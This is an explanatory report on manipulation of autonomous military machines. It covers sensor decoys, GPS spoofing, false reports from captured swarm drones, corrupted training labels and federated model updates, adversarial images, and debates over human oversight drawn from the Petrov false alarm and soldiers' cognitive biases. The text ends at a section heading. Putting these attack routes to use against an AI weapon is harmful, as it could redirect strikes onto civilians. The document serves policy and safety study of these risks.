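# Manipulation and Undue Influence as Risks for Autonomous Military Machines

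## What it means to manipulate a military machine

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it. It acts on camera images, navigation signals, reports from other machines, and the software and orders that people gave it before launch. An adversary who controls any of these inputs can steer it. Soldiers have always fallen for deception in war. Computers can now be deceived too, and people who study these weapons disagree about whether that makes deception easier.

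A trial in Sweden shows how many things could go wrong when a military machine chooses a target. In January 2026, a small BAE Systems drone called ALMA, running software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems, flew over a snow-covered test range and detected several objects. It ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and released an explosive. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), people defined the mission, set its limits and pressed the start button, and a pilot stood by on a working link but never had to step in. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that the drone relied on a map that a person had drawn.

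Few details of this flight are public. InternetUA points out that BAE's press release about the three-day event in Karlskoga does not mention a hit. *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), by Scaleout's engineers, describes a strike demonstration in Karlskoga, but this may well have been another flight. The account names a different airframe, and its list of target types (missile launcher, command vehicle, radar vehicle) does not include an engineering vehicle. It still explains step by step how this kind of software gets from a camera image to an attack.

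### What the drone had to get right

For a strike like this to go as intended, all of the following had to hold:

- The shape in the camera image was a vehicle of the type on the label. In the company's demonstration, as Pixel Magazine's *Start-up da NATO leva IA autónoma a drones de reconhecimento e ataque* (2026) describes it, the screen shows a vehicle label with an identification probability of 89%, and then the drone fires automatically.
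- A vehicle of that type was as big as the figure in the drone's memory. The drone had no depth sensor and worked out distance from apparent size. In the simplest form of that calculation, distance = *f* × *H* / *h*, where *f* is the focal length of the camera in pixels, *H* the stored height of the vehicle and *h* its height in the image. A mock-up half the proper height comes out twice as far away as it is.
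- The drone was where its navigation put it, and the camera pointed where the software had it pointing.
- Successive sightings were sightings of the same object.
- This object deserved attack ahead of the others. The software runs all current detections through a weighted scoring formula, which people configure for the mission, and passes on the top scorer.
- When the vehicle dropped out of view, it stayed near its last recorded position, and whatever the camera picked up there next was the same vehicle.
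- The map was right, the vehicles of the listed types inside it belonged to the enemy, and nobody was standing next to them whom the drone ought to spare.

Scaleout describes no step in which the software checks whose vehicle is in the picture. The people who chose the target types and drew the map assumed it would be an enemy vehicle, and the drone operated on that assumption.

Scaleout reports that position estimates from single frames were off by 0.5 to 5 per cent, and that a running average weighted towards the more confident detections settled within one or two metres of the target. Averaging works because random errors point in all directions and cancel out, but it does not remove an error that always points the same way. If a false navigation signal shifts the drone's computed position 50 metres to the east, every frame puts the target 50 metres too far east, and so does the average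 of a thousand frames. The errors an adversary introduces tend to be of this kind, which is why a system can be very robust against bad weather and still be easy to mislead.

Weapons like this have already been used in war. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone on its way to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage say they can prove that Russia lets artificial intelligence choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) identifies the onboard computer as an Nvidia Jetson Orin. Scaleout's test drone carried a computer from the same product family.

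### Terms

The definition of an autonomous weapon system at the top follows the US Department of Defense. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard" view and note that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share it. A weapon that can proceed without an operator counts as autonomous even if an operator can override it. The definition is broad enough to include landmines, missile interceptors, and the Israeli Harpy, a munition in service since the 1990s that hunts for radar transmitters whose location was unknown at launch. In 2026, a UN expert group agreed on similar wording for *lethal* autonomous weapons, adding the condition that the engagement can result in loss of life.

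Lundgren and Wood think the standard definition is too broad, since read literally it also covers attack dogs and perhaps human soldiers. Narrower definitions also have problems. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding higher-level intent, which let it declare that it had no such weapons. The broad definition is better for discussing manipulation, because a definition that required weapons to understand intent would partly settle the question of whether a lack of understanding makes them easy to fool.

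Some machines fall just outside this category. *The Army has received its first swarm drones*, from Norway's defence research institute (FFI), describes the Norwegian army's new swarm, which can search an area for enemy targets but leaves an operator to decide what to do about them. A false target can still get into the swarm's report, and the operator may or may not catch it.

Manipulation means deliberately causing a machine or a person to act against their own side's purpose by controlling what they perceive or what others tell them. Undue influence is influence on a machine's actions by a source that has no authority over the machine or exceeds the authority it has. The two often overlap because an enemy never has authority over the other side's weapons. However, an allied officer who redirects another unit's drone in good faith and based on true information exerts undue influence without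 manipulation.

Spoofing and decoys recur throughout this report. Spoofing is sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as genuine, such as one from a ground transmitter that imitates navigation satellites. A decoy is an object or emitter designed to make the enemy mistake it for a real target or threat. Examples include an inflatable tank and a cheap transmitter that imitates an air-defence radar to draw in a Harpy.

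### Can a machine be deceived?

Strictly speaking, it may not be possible to deceive a machine. The philosopher Thomas Carson defines deception as intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs, and psychologists who study lying usually require a second person too. Military manuals make the same assumption, since they are about misleading an enemy commander. If a false signal sends an autonomous weapon into the sea, nobody had a false belief that made it turn. The commander who launched it may be wrong afterwards about where it is, but that mistake did not cause the crash.

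Some critics of autonomous weapons use "deceived" as shorthand for cases in which a deceptive strategy disrupts what the weapon does. They admit some unease about the anthropomorphism and insist that the people who develop and use the weapon remain responsible. Biologists have been less hesitant to use the word. In work on the evolution of deception, Charles Bond and Michael Robinson define it as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator. This definition covers the cuckoo's egg without any theory of what the host bird believes. It also covers the drone. The drone stores a position and a label in its memory and works only if these match the world, and somebody gains when they don't.

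The shorthand is fine, but it can hide a practical difference. Deceiving a general takes a story, preferably one the general already half believes. US Army doctrine calls this use of existing beliefs Magruder's principle, and the standard example is from 1944, when the Allies reinforced the German expectation of a landing at the Pas-de-Calais. Deceiving the Swedish drone takes only an input that pushes a score past a threshold, and that input may look like nothing in particular to a person standing next to it.

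### Four routes of influence

An adversary can manipulate an autonomous weapon through what its sensors detect, its navigation signals, the data other machines send it, and what its builders and commanders put into it.

The oldest way to manipulate a military machine is through its sensors. During the Vietnam War, American aircraft dropped electronic detectors along jungle trails, and the readings helped to direct bombers. Communist soldiers put bags of urine next to the chemical "people sniffers" and played tapes of vehicle noise to the microphones. The bombers then attacked guerrillas who were not there, though nobody had tampered with a computer.

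Satellite navigation can also be manipulated. A receiver computes its position from very faint signals, so a stronger transmitter nearby can supply false ones. Suppose a drone has orders to attack only inside a box on a map. If a false signal shifts its computed position 500 metres west, the drone will count vehicles up to 500 metres beyond the box's eastern edge as inside it, even if its camera and recognition model are working perfectly. Scaleout describes its test as a flight without "GPS-assisted handholding", but the same article lists GPS drift among the sources of error, so satellite positioning seems to have played some part.

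A newer way to manipulate a military machine is through the other machines that share data with it. Scaleout's drone records each detection in a small database and shares it with the ground station and other drones, immediately if there is a radio link and later if there isn't. If an enemy captures one drone in the group or feeds it false data, the others receive its entries as friendly reports. A false report of a missile launcher can then draw another drone to an empty field, or to one with people in it. This is partly a near-future risk, because the drones already share detections but Scaleout presents handing targets from drone to drone as the next step.

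Builders and commanders give the machine inputs such as training images, software updates, the target list and the map. Mislabelling is the plainest example of how these can be corrupted. If someone labels enough pictures of lorries "missile launcher", the model will learn to report launchers where there are lorries. Many people handle these inputs. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes a partnership to train models on synthetic data and improve them further in the field, and the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* (2026) reports that Scaleout's method can adapt a desert model to a city within a day. The method is federated learning, in which each unit trains on its own data and sends only the changes to its model to a central computer, which merges them and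 returns the result to every unit. When one battalion meets a new kind of camouflage, all the others benefit, but a corrupted update would spread the same way. Because the raw images never leave the unit, nobody at the centre could inspect the pictures behind that update.

The routes differ a lot in reach. A dummy vehicle has to be in the right field on the right day, and it misleads only what flies past. A compromised update can be installed in every drone of the fleet months before the battle.

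### Malfunction, jamming and seizure

A weapon can also hit the wrong target without enemy interference. Heavy fog caused problems for Scaleout's detection models, and in 1983 Soviet early-warning satellites registered sunlight glinting off clouds as missile launches. These are malfunctions because nobody caused them on purpose, but an adversary may be able to recreate the conditions that led to them.

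Jamming denies information and does not falsify it. A jammer drowns the signal in noise and leaves the receiver with nothing, while a spoofer leaves it with something wrong. A report from Ukraine in the AI Incident Database shows plain jamming at work: Russian jammers broke the link between pilots and their drones, and the drones crashed. The next pilot had a Bumblebee, a drone that can fly the last stretch by itself. He and a colleague compared the camera image with a digital map, agreed on a building, and he flipped a switch to let it go. (A person had chosen the target, so on that flight the Bumblebee was not an autonomous weapon in the sense used above.)

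Jamming is a major reason armies want autonomy. A drone that needs no link to its pilot gives a jammer one less thing to attack, but it also has no pilot who might notice that it is targeting the wrong building. The reported Swedish strike did not test the effect of losing the pilot, who stayed connected throughout.

An attacker can also seize control of a drone by breaking into its command channel and flying it himself, without needing to mislead its sensors. A forged order is a borderline case between seizure and manipulation. It counts as manipulation as long as the weapon still selects targets with its own software, but on a false premise. Seizure can also lead to manipulation, when an attacker takes over one drone and uses it to mislead the rest.

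A ruse is lawful deception in war, such as camouflage, a dummy tank or a false radio message. Perfidy is unlawful deception that abuses the enemy's trust in legal protection, as when fighters approach under a red cross in order to attack.

### Easier to mislead than whom?

People who call machines gullible are usually comparing them with a human, but rarely the same one. An image analyst with an afternoon and three other sources to check will probably do better than a drone that spends 30 milliseconds on a frame, but a frightened nineteen-year-old at a checkpoint at night might not. The comparison depends just as much on the task. No pilot in a moving aircraft could fix a distant vehicle's position to within two metres by eye, but nothing in Scaleout's description would help a drone tell whether the men beside the vehicle are repairing it or trying to surrender.

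People disagree about whether machines are easier to manipulate than humans. Some think machines are easier to manipulate because they lack context and lived experience. Others think humans are, because of their fear, fatigue and loyalties. A third group rejects the comparison because soldiers and machines now work from the same screens and data, so one deception can mislead both. These groups differ over which humans machines should be compared with, and at which tasks, but they often leave this unstated.

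## The view that machines are easier to mislead because they lack context

If an army programs its autonomous weapons to leave funeral processions alone, its enemy can move fighters by putting a coffin at the head of the column. If the weapons spare children and recognise them by their height, fighters can walk on their knees. Critics of autonomous weapons use both examples, and they admit that a soldier might fall for these tricks too. But a soldier has been to funerals, so he may notice without being told to check that nobody in the column is old, or that the cemetery is in the other direction.

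The roboticist Noel Sharkey, who developed much of this argument with Amanda Sharkey, thinks autonomous weapons would fall for many tricks that people would catch. One reason is that their sensors respond to things people cannot perceive. High-frequency sound or a few dots that mean nothing to a passer-by can change what a machine detects. In Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*, Sharkey imagines a weapon that mistakes a hot dog stand for a tank.

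Another reason is that programmers have to think of a trick beforehand, while the enemy can invent new ones later. In 2012 the US Department of Defense listed "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the things that developers of autonomous weapons should minimise. Sharkey finds this baffling, because nobody can minimise what they cannot anticipate. That is a little unfair, because a commander can reduce the number of surprises without knowing what they would be, for example by sending a weapon over open sea for ten minutes instead of having it circle a city all day. But the safety then comes from the commander's restrictions, not from the weapon's ability to cope with surprises.

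Patching the software after each trick can also make things worse. If tank crews learn to give their vehicles the heat signature of a lorry, the other side may add lorries to its weapons' target list, and those weapons will then kill lorry drivers.

### Why more rules may not help

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued at a UN meeting in Geneva that writing better rules cannot solve this problem. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) says military rules are vague on purpose because whoever writes them expects a trained person to work out on the spot how they apply. A program needs the conditions for each action spelled out.

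Suchman's main example is the rule that soldiers may attack combatants but not civilians. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense to tell them apart, and the 1977 protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Neither gives a programmer anything to turn into a recognition algorithm. Soldiers make the distinction using what armies call situational awareness, an understanding of the politics, culture and economy of a place as well as the military facts. Suchman thinks nobody can translate this understanding into code.

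Suchman borrows a distinction from David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the American "Star Wars" missile defence programme in the 1980s. Software can follow its specification perfectly and still have no way to assess whether the specification fits the situation. Simulations can test whether software follows its specification, but testing whether the specification fits takes repeated trials in realistic conditions, which she thought impossible for complex weapons with deadly consequences. This part of the argument is dated, since developers now plan to keep training their models in the field.

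Her point about opponents has held up better. Robots do well on assembly lines because engineers arrange the line to suit the robot. Even in an Amazon warehouse, Suchman remarks in AI Now Institute's *What is AI Part 2*, people fill the gaps that the machines leave. In a war, however good a weapon's sensors are, the other side works hard to find out what its designers assumed and then to break those assumptions.

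In 2016, Suchman claimed that nobody had made progress on situational awareness. Models that can describe a scene in words came later, and whether they resist manipulation any better has to be tested. Her argument is about recognising people, and she excluded defensive weapons that react to unambiguous signals from an incoming uncrewed device.

### A person who can see the bus

If machines lack context, one remedy is to involve a person who has it. In *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) argue that a human in the decision can act as a "fail-safe", because no human operator would mistake a school bus for an ostrich. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers altered pictures of school buses so slightly that people hardly noticed, and an image classifier labelled them ostriches. In another experiment, researchers used a cheap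 projector to change the light on a stop sign, and a model read it as a 30 mph speed limit.

People who hold this view can accept that autonomous weapons might one day make fewer mistakes on average than conscientious soldiers. The remaining mistakes might still include disasters that any person would have prevented, and an army that compares only average error rates would miss this.

The fail-safe works only if the operator can see the bus itself, because the alteration that fools the model doesn't fool a person. An operator who sees only the word "ostrich" on a screen, or in a war the word "launcher", has no advantage over the model. An automated explanation of the label may not help either. In an experiment that Amoroso and colleagues describe, researchers altered a picture of a truck so that the model still labelled it correctly, but the explanation attributed the label to the cloudy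 sky. Amoroso and colleagues concede that an enemy could attack decision aids in this way, so their fail-safe depends on what the operator can check independently.

### The night of 26 September 1983

People who hold this view most often cite Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who did not believe a computer warning of an American missile attack. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, he was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet early-warning satellites, when a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a red screen. The system had registered a missile leaving the United States and rated the reliability of the alert as "highest". It then registered four more launches, and the display changed to "missile strike". According to the Sun Journal, 80 technicians and 40 officers jumped up and looked at Petrov, who shouted into an intercom for them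 to sit down and get on with their work.

The alarm came at a tense time. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Soviet leaders had worried for two years about an American first strike.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault. The operators could also look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch, according to Podvig (2025) in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. According to the London think tank Chatham House, however, the other satellites agreed with the alarm, and bad weather prevented a visual check. Radar operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles, but the protocol required him to rely on the computer.

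He had several reasons for doubt:

- An American attack out of nowhere seemed unlikely, even that autumn.
- If the Americans did attack, they would not do it with five missiles.
- The satellite system had entered service only nine months earlier, and people knew that it gave false alarms. Petrov had been debugging its main computer for weeks.
- The alert was too good. A detection had to pass 28 or 29 checks, he recalled in an interview for BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), and he was not sure that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions.

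Petrov phoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew he had been right. He said afterwards he had thought the odds were 50-50.

Podvig thinks the alarm had probably gone up the whole chain of command automatically, and that Petrov's contribution was to tell headquarters it was false. In popular versions, he keeps the alarm from his superiors and saves the world. There were several layers of command above him, and false alarms reached the top fairly regularly. Soviet plans also called for waiting to launch until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. That night the leadership would at most have sent a preliminary command, which opens the channels for a launch order without giving one. Petrov made a good decision under great pressure, but a nuclear war was very unlikely whatever he reported.

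Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The designers of the Soviet satellites had chosen a viewing angle meant to avoid problems with reflected sunlight. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile stands out against black space and, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains, natural phenomena are less likely to resemble one. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, a missile field in Montana and the satellite on watch lined up. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that high clouds then reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and that the missile count rose to five as one cloud after another caught the light.

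The Petrov case is limited evidence about deception because nobody was trying to fool him. Clouds caused the false alarm, so any resemblance to a real American attack would have been chance. An enemy who wanted the Soviet Union to believe in an attack would have shown Petrov hundreds of missiles. Two accidents suggest how a more realistic false attack might be received. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site, showing off the equipment to a visiting party official, ran a training program on the live computer without telling anyone. What looked like a missile attack from China reached every higher command centre, and the warning army called it off about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In November 1979 somebody at the American warning centre loaded an exercise tape by mistake. The National Security Archive quotes an account of the president's security adviser, Zbigniew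 Brzezinski, sitting alone in the night and not waking his wife because he thought everyone would be dead in half an hour. That alarm was dismissed because other warning systems detected no missiles. Nothing in the simulated attack itself showed that it was false, because somebody had designed it to look real.

Whether an autonomous system would have fired in Petrov's place in September 1983 depends on how it was programmed. Scientific American attributes a stronger conclusion to Sharkey, that "given those inputs, an autonomous system would have decided to fire." This is true of a system that fires at every alert of the highest reliability, but not of one with a rule to ignore attacks by fewer than a hundred missiles. Chatham House notes that programmers could include the number of missiles as a factor. However, they would have had to think of it before the alert, while Petrov could think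 of it that night.

### What context does to an alarm

Probability theory can make "context" more precise. The rule is Bayes' theorem, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(alarm if attack) / P(alarm if no attack)

The numbers in this example are invented. On a calm night, the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 100,000. The detector catches 99 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful night in 1,000. The fraction on the right is then 0.99 / 0.001 = 990. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99,999 by 990 gives about 1 to 101, so even after an alarm the probability of an attack is only about 1 per cent. Counting nights gives the same answer, since in 100,000 nights there will be about 100 false alarms and one real attack.

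Now the officer sees that there are only five missiles. Suppose 1 per cent of real attacks would look like this, but half of all false alarms would. This detail multiplies the odds of a real attack by 0.01 / 0.5, or one fiftieth, and the probability drops to about 1 in 5,000.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After the alarm | After seeing only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (calm night) | 1% | 0.02% |
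| 1 in 1,000 (crisis) | 50% | 2% |
| 1 in 2 (detector that ignores the prior) | 99.9% | 95% |

The last row shows a machine without context. It assigns equal probability to attack and peace before reading the sensor, so its probability of an attack rises to almost 100 per cent after the alarm and is still 95 per cent after it detects only five missiles. If it fired at every alarm, about 100 of every 101 retaliatory strikes would be against a country that had not attacked.

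Real warning systems produce many alarms. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reports that in 1979 and 1980 American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conference calls a year about possible missile launches. Each began with a real physical signal. Fewer than 100 a year looked like a possible threat to North America, and none was an attack.

The same problem affects drones. The probability attached to a vehicle label, such as the 89 per cent in the Swedish demonstration, usually reflects the mix of pictures that the model trained on. If half of those pictures showed missile launchers, the model in effect starts from even odds that a vehicle is a launcher. Over a town with one launcher among ten thousand lorries, most of the vehicles it labels as launchers will be lorries.

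A computer can easily multiply by a prior, and a programmer who knows the local numbers can put them in. The harder problem is that an enemy can choose the details. Suppose the fake attack has 500 missiles, and that half of real attacks look like this but only 1 per cent of accidental false alarms do. Seeing 500 missiles then multiplies the odds of a real attack by 50. On the calm night the probability of attack rises from 1 to 33 per cent, and in a crisis from 50 to 98 per cent. Someone who reasons perfectly but considers only attacks and accidents will fall for a well-made fake more readily than for a clumsy one. To resist the fake, they must also judge how likely it is that somebody wants them to see 500 missiles.

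Two American senators who investigated the false alarms of 1980 worried that an adversary might feed stray data into the warning system until nobody trusted it. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that training operators to expect this would affect their judgement too. An officer who always suspects fake data may dismiss warnings of a real attack.

### What lived experience could supply

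People who say that machines lack lived experience could mean that the machines don't know what is normal, don't understand what people are trying to do, or can't sense when something is wrong. Engineers are more likely to be able to fix some of these problems than others.

Much of what is normal can be counted and stored in a computer, such as how many lorries use a road on a Tuesday or how often a satellite gives false alarms at the equinox. Extra sensors also help. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began to use a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, so that it could always see the American missile fields from two very different angles. Forden and colleagues note that at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections. The second view can replace part of the judgement Petrov used, but it would not stop an enemy who falsifies the data after it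 leaves both satellites. An enemy can also change what is normal by running bread vans along a road for months before putting weapons in one.

Knowing what is normal can also mislead people. When the Korean airliner strayed into Soviet airspace, the Soviet controllers had plenty of context, but it suggested that the aircraft was a spy plane. Chatham House recounts that an American spy plane with a similar outline was flying nearby that night. The two tracks crossed on the radar, and the controllers kept following the wrong aircraft. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, but this did not alarm anyone on the ground.

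An understanding of people's purposes is harder to replace. Petrov's thought that nobody starts a war with five missiles was a judgment about what a war planner wants. A programmer can turn that judgment into a rule, but Petrov did not need the rule, and the same understanding would have helped him assess a different alarm. More cameras may reveal a rifle under a mourner's coat, but they cannot show why a column of unarmed men is walking towards a bridge. Data may do better, because people have written a great deal about why they do things, and models trained on this writing can answer questions about funerals. However, an enemy who knows how the models answer can stage a funeral to mislead them.

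Software can approximate even the human sense that something is wrong. It can measure how far an input lies from everything in its training data and not act when the distance is too great. But battlefields are full of strange, harmless things that would trigger this check, and some fakes would pass it because they look ordinary to the software. The response to a suspicious input also matters. The American checklists in 1980 had no option for an operator who did not trust the display. An autonomous weapon could be programmed to break off and fly home when an input looks suspicious, but an enemy who learned how to trigger this response could send every weapon home.

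People also need time to doubt. Sharkey cites psychological research suggesting that people who do not think for at least a minute tend to overlook contradictory information and suppress doubt. An operator watching a drone in its final dive has seconds rather than the minutes Petrov had, so even one with Petrov's experience may be unable to use it.

Petrov's suspicion came partly from weeks of debugging the computer, a specialised kind of experience. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues, who also had ordinary human experience, would all have passed the alarm on as real.

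### One selected success

Petrov's case is a single famous success, so it cannot show how often people catch a machine's errors. People tell his story because he was right. If ten other officers had believed a false alarm and a superior had corrected them an hour later, probably nobody would have written about it.

In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Soviet missile forces. Podvig reports that only one of them obeyed and that the others recognised the order as a mistake. This less famous case is much stronger evidence than one officer's correct judgement on one night, because it covers many centres and includes the one that failed. The centres' responses were not independent, though, since they shared the same training and received the order on the same peaceful day, and some may have phoned each other. The account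 also comes from a single book.

American crews did worse in June 1980. A faulty 47-cent chip put random numbers of incoming missiles on the displays. The operators had satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet the duty controller at Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Three days later the fault came back and the command gave the same order, although by then everyone knew the system was producing errors. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything." Starting the engines was easy to reverse, and nobody launched a missile.

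These cases support a limited version of the view. People who have time, a second source of information and some reason to distrust their equipment often notice when a machine has gone wrong, and an autonomous weapon with none of these would not. But the errors came from clouds, a chip and a technical fault, not from an adversary who had studied the officers on duty and was trying to deceive them. Critics such as the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller think that this side of the debate overrates soldiers, and Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic have replied to this criticism.

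## The view that human soldiers are easier to mislead

Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare these weapons with an ideal soldier who does not exist, one who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger out of his decisions and does what he meant to do. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and prejudiced, and Heller expects that machines will one day obey the laws of war better than humans do. He writes about unlawful killing rather than deception, but a soldier who misreads an innocent scene can also misread one that an enemy has arranged, so much of Heller's evidence also applies to deception.

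Heller's main example comes from Human Rights Watch. Two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, yelling at them to stop. Human Rights Watch expects a human soldier to recognise the fear and the game, whereas a machine might register two armed people and a third running towards it. Heller accepts that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing helpful, a human is better equipped to understand the scene. He then makes the example more realistic. The soldier is a new recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. There is fighting all around him, and the boys are fifteen. He still knows as much about mothers and children, but Heller thinks he is now very likely to make a serious mistake.

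This is an answer to the argument from lived experience. The experience helps only if the soldier can use it when he needs it, and an enemy can pick a moment when he can't.

### Biases an enemy could use

Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Heller cites an estimate that people use fast thinking for almost 95 per cent of their decisions, and he suspects that the share is even higher in combat. Fast thinking relies on rules of thumb, which go wrong in regular ways called cognitive biases. This regularity helps a deceiver, who has to know in advance which mistake the target will make. Heller lists the biases to explain honest mistakes and mostly doesn't say how a deceiver could use them, but the uses are not hard to work out.

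Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief and to discount the rest. In 2021 an American drone strike on a car in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had expected a suicide attack from a car of that make and model in that location. An Air Force general who investigated the strike blamed confirmation bias, because the operators had discounted signs that did not fit, such as people moving around the compound unexpectedly. Nobody had set out to deceive the operators. But Magruder's principle applies to a drone crew as well as to a general, and an enemy who knew what the crew expected to see could have staged it without a very good imitation.

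Anchoring bias is the tendency to give too much weight to the information that comes first. Researchers tested it on operators of the American Patriot air defence system, who watched aircraft appear one at a time on a display and judged which ones to attack. Each aircraft made some moves that suggested a friend and some that suggested an enemy. The earlier the misleading information came, the more likely the operators were to rely on it, and accurate information that arrived later often failed to change their decision. A deceiver should therefore concentrate on presenting false information early. This experiment comes closer to a test of deception than any other evidence in Heller's article, because the researchers controlled when the misleading cue appeared.

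Availability bias makes an event seem likely if examples come easily to mind. A soldier who has survived an ambush by a man with a rifle under his robes will suspect the next man in robes. An enemy can stage a few memorable attacks of one kind to keep soldiers watching for it while he prepares another. He may also want them to shoot innocent men in robes, since that turns the population against the soldiers. Heller adds that people overrate dangers they can merely imagine, so a rumour might mislead soldiers nearly as effectively as an ambush.

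Another of his examples weakens the claim that people have the advantage of context. In a scenario invented by the RAND Corporation, a commander hears that three enemy officials in tan uniforms are travelling in a white Jeep with a black roof. He finds such a Jeep and destroys it, killing civilians, because he never asked how common these Jeeps were. Most cars in the area matched the description. Like the detector that ignores the prior, the commander failed to consider what was normal in that place, though he could have found out.

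People also misjudge each other's intentions. They tend to ascribe their own attitudes to people they think resemble them and to rely on stereotypes when judging others. In one experiment, American military cadets who had just seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing more often mistook a tool for a gun. An infiltrator can benefit from both tendencies by looking like the soldiers he wants to approach. They may then assume his intentions are like theirs, while suspecting a harmless farmer who looks different.

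### Why training helps so little

Noel Sharkey's answer to human error is to train soldiers better, but Heller thinks the evidence is against this. The US Army has looked at techniques such as considering the opposite of the decision one is about to make, and concluded that soldiers in combat may not have time for them. Telling people about their biases does not reliably help, though telling them they will have to answer for their decisions helps somewhat. Asking people to suppress their emotions can make the emotions stronger.

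Experience may not do much to protect soldiers from being misled. In a realistic simulation, naval air-defence officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft using radar emissions, flight schedules, radio replies and other clues. They ignored base rates, favoured evidence that supported their conclusions and did not consider how reliable their sources were. Experienced officers had the same biases as trainees. The neglect of reliability matters most to anyone planning a deception, because a planted report works only if the recipient gives it as much weight as a real one.

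One method that looks promising is to change the situation in which people choose, as when a cafeteria puts the healthy food first. Heller objects that armies cannot choose the situations their soldiers face. Deception makes this problem worse, because the enemy then creates some of those situations.

### Whether a machine has to expect a story

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that people under stress fit new information into the story they already expect, and distort or neglect whatever contradicts it. He calls this "scenario fulfilment" and cites the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that machines need not share this weakness, because a robot can be built to weigh contradictory evidence as readily as any other.

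By Bayes' theorem, if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, each one multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by its own factor, just as the alarm and the missile count each multiplied the odds of an attack in Petrov's case.

Since the order of multiplication makes no difference, a program that follows this rule has no anchoring bias. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the odds start out even. A false signal planted by an enemy multiplies them by 10, the aircraft's steady climb divides them by 4, and its reply on the radio divides them by 5. The final probability that it is hostile is 33 per cent in any order, but the probabilities along the way differ:

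| Order of evidence | After the first piece | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| False signal, climb, reply | 91% | 71% | 33% |
| Climb, reply, false signal | 20% | 5% | 33% |

If the program fires as soon as the probability reaches 90 per cent, it destroys the aircraft in the top row before the aircraft can answer the radio. The order of the evidence matters again, even though the program has no emotions and has made no error in arithmetic. Requiring the program to wait for all three pieces of evidence would prevent this, but it would also give a real attacker more time.

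Arkin is right about what engineers could build, but that doesn't mean they have built it. The Swedish drone's software assumed that anything it detected near a vehicle's last recorded position was the same vehicle, so it fitted new sightings to an existing expectation. The designers had a good reason for this assumption, because without it the tracker would lose its target whenever a tree blocked the view.

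### Certification instead of control

Many critics want "meaningful human control" over every autonomous weapon. A common version requires a person who is fully aware of the situation in the target area, has enough time to think about the target and can stop the attack quickly. Heller replies that this standard again assumes an ideal soldier, this time one who supervises a machine. Someone in that role has the ordinary human biases and some extra ones. He may trust the machine too much, and warning him that it makes mistakes can lead him to trust it too little. He also has to stay alert through hours when nothing happens. Heller expects this kind of control to become impossible as weapons get faster and operate in swarms.

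Heller prefers what the engineer M. L. Cummings calls "meaningful human certification". Before the battle, people decide that a certain type of target is lawful and establish that the weapon can carry out the mission at least as well as human soldiers. They can do this when they are rested, not under fire, and able to debate with colleagues. Heller claims only that these conditions allow slow thinking, not that the people are free of bias.

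Certification would make it much harder for an enemy to rush or frighten the people who decide, but it would also remove them from the field, where they might notice a trick. Certifiers can test a weapon against every dummy vehicle they know about, but not against one the enemy builds later. An enemy who captures a certified weapon can test new dummies on it with as little time pressure as the certifiers had. The certificate would therefore have to lapse when the enemy's methods change, and somebody in the field would have to notice the change.

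An army may not have to choose between relying on people and relying on machines. Davidovic (2025), in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, argues that people can control military AI in various ways and that useful policies need a careful taxonomy of them. For instance, a certified weapon could still have an operator who can call it back.

### Bribes, threats and exhaustion

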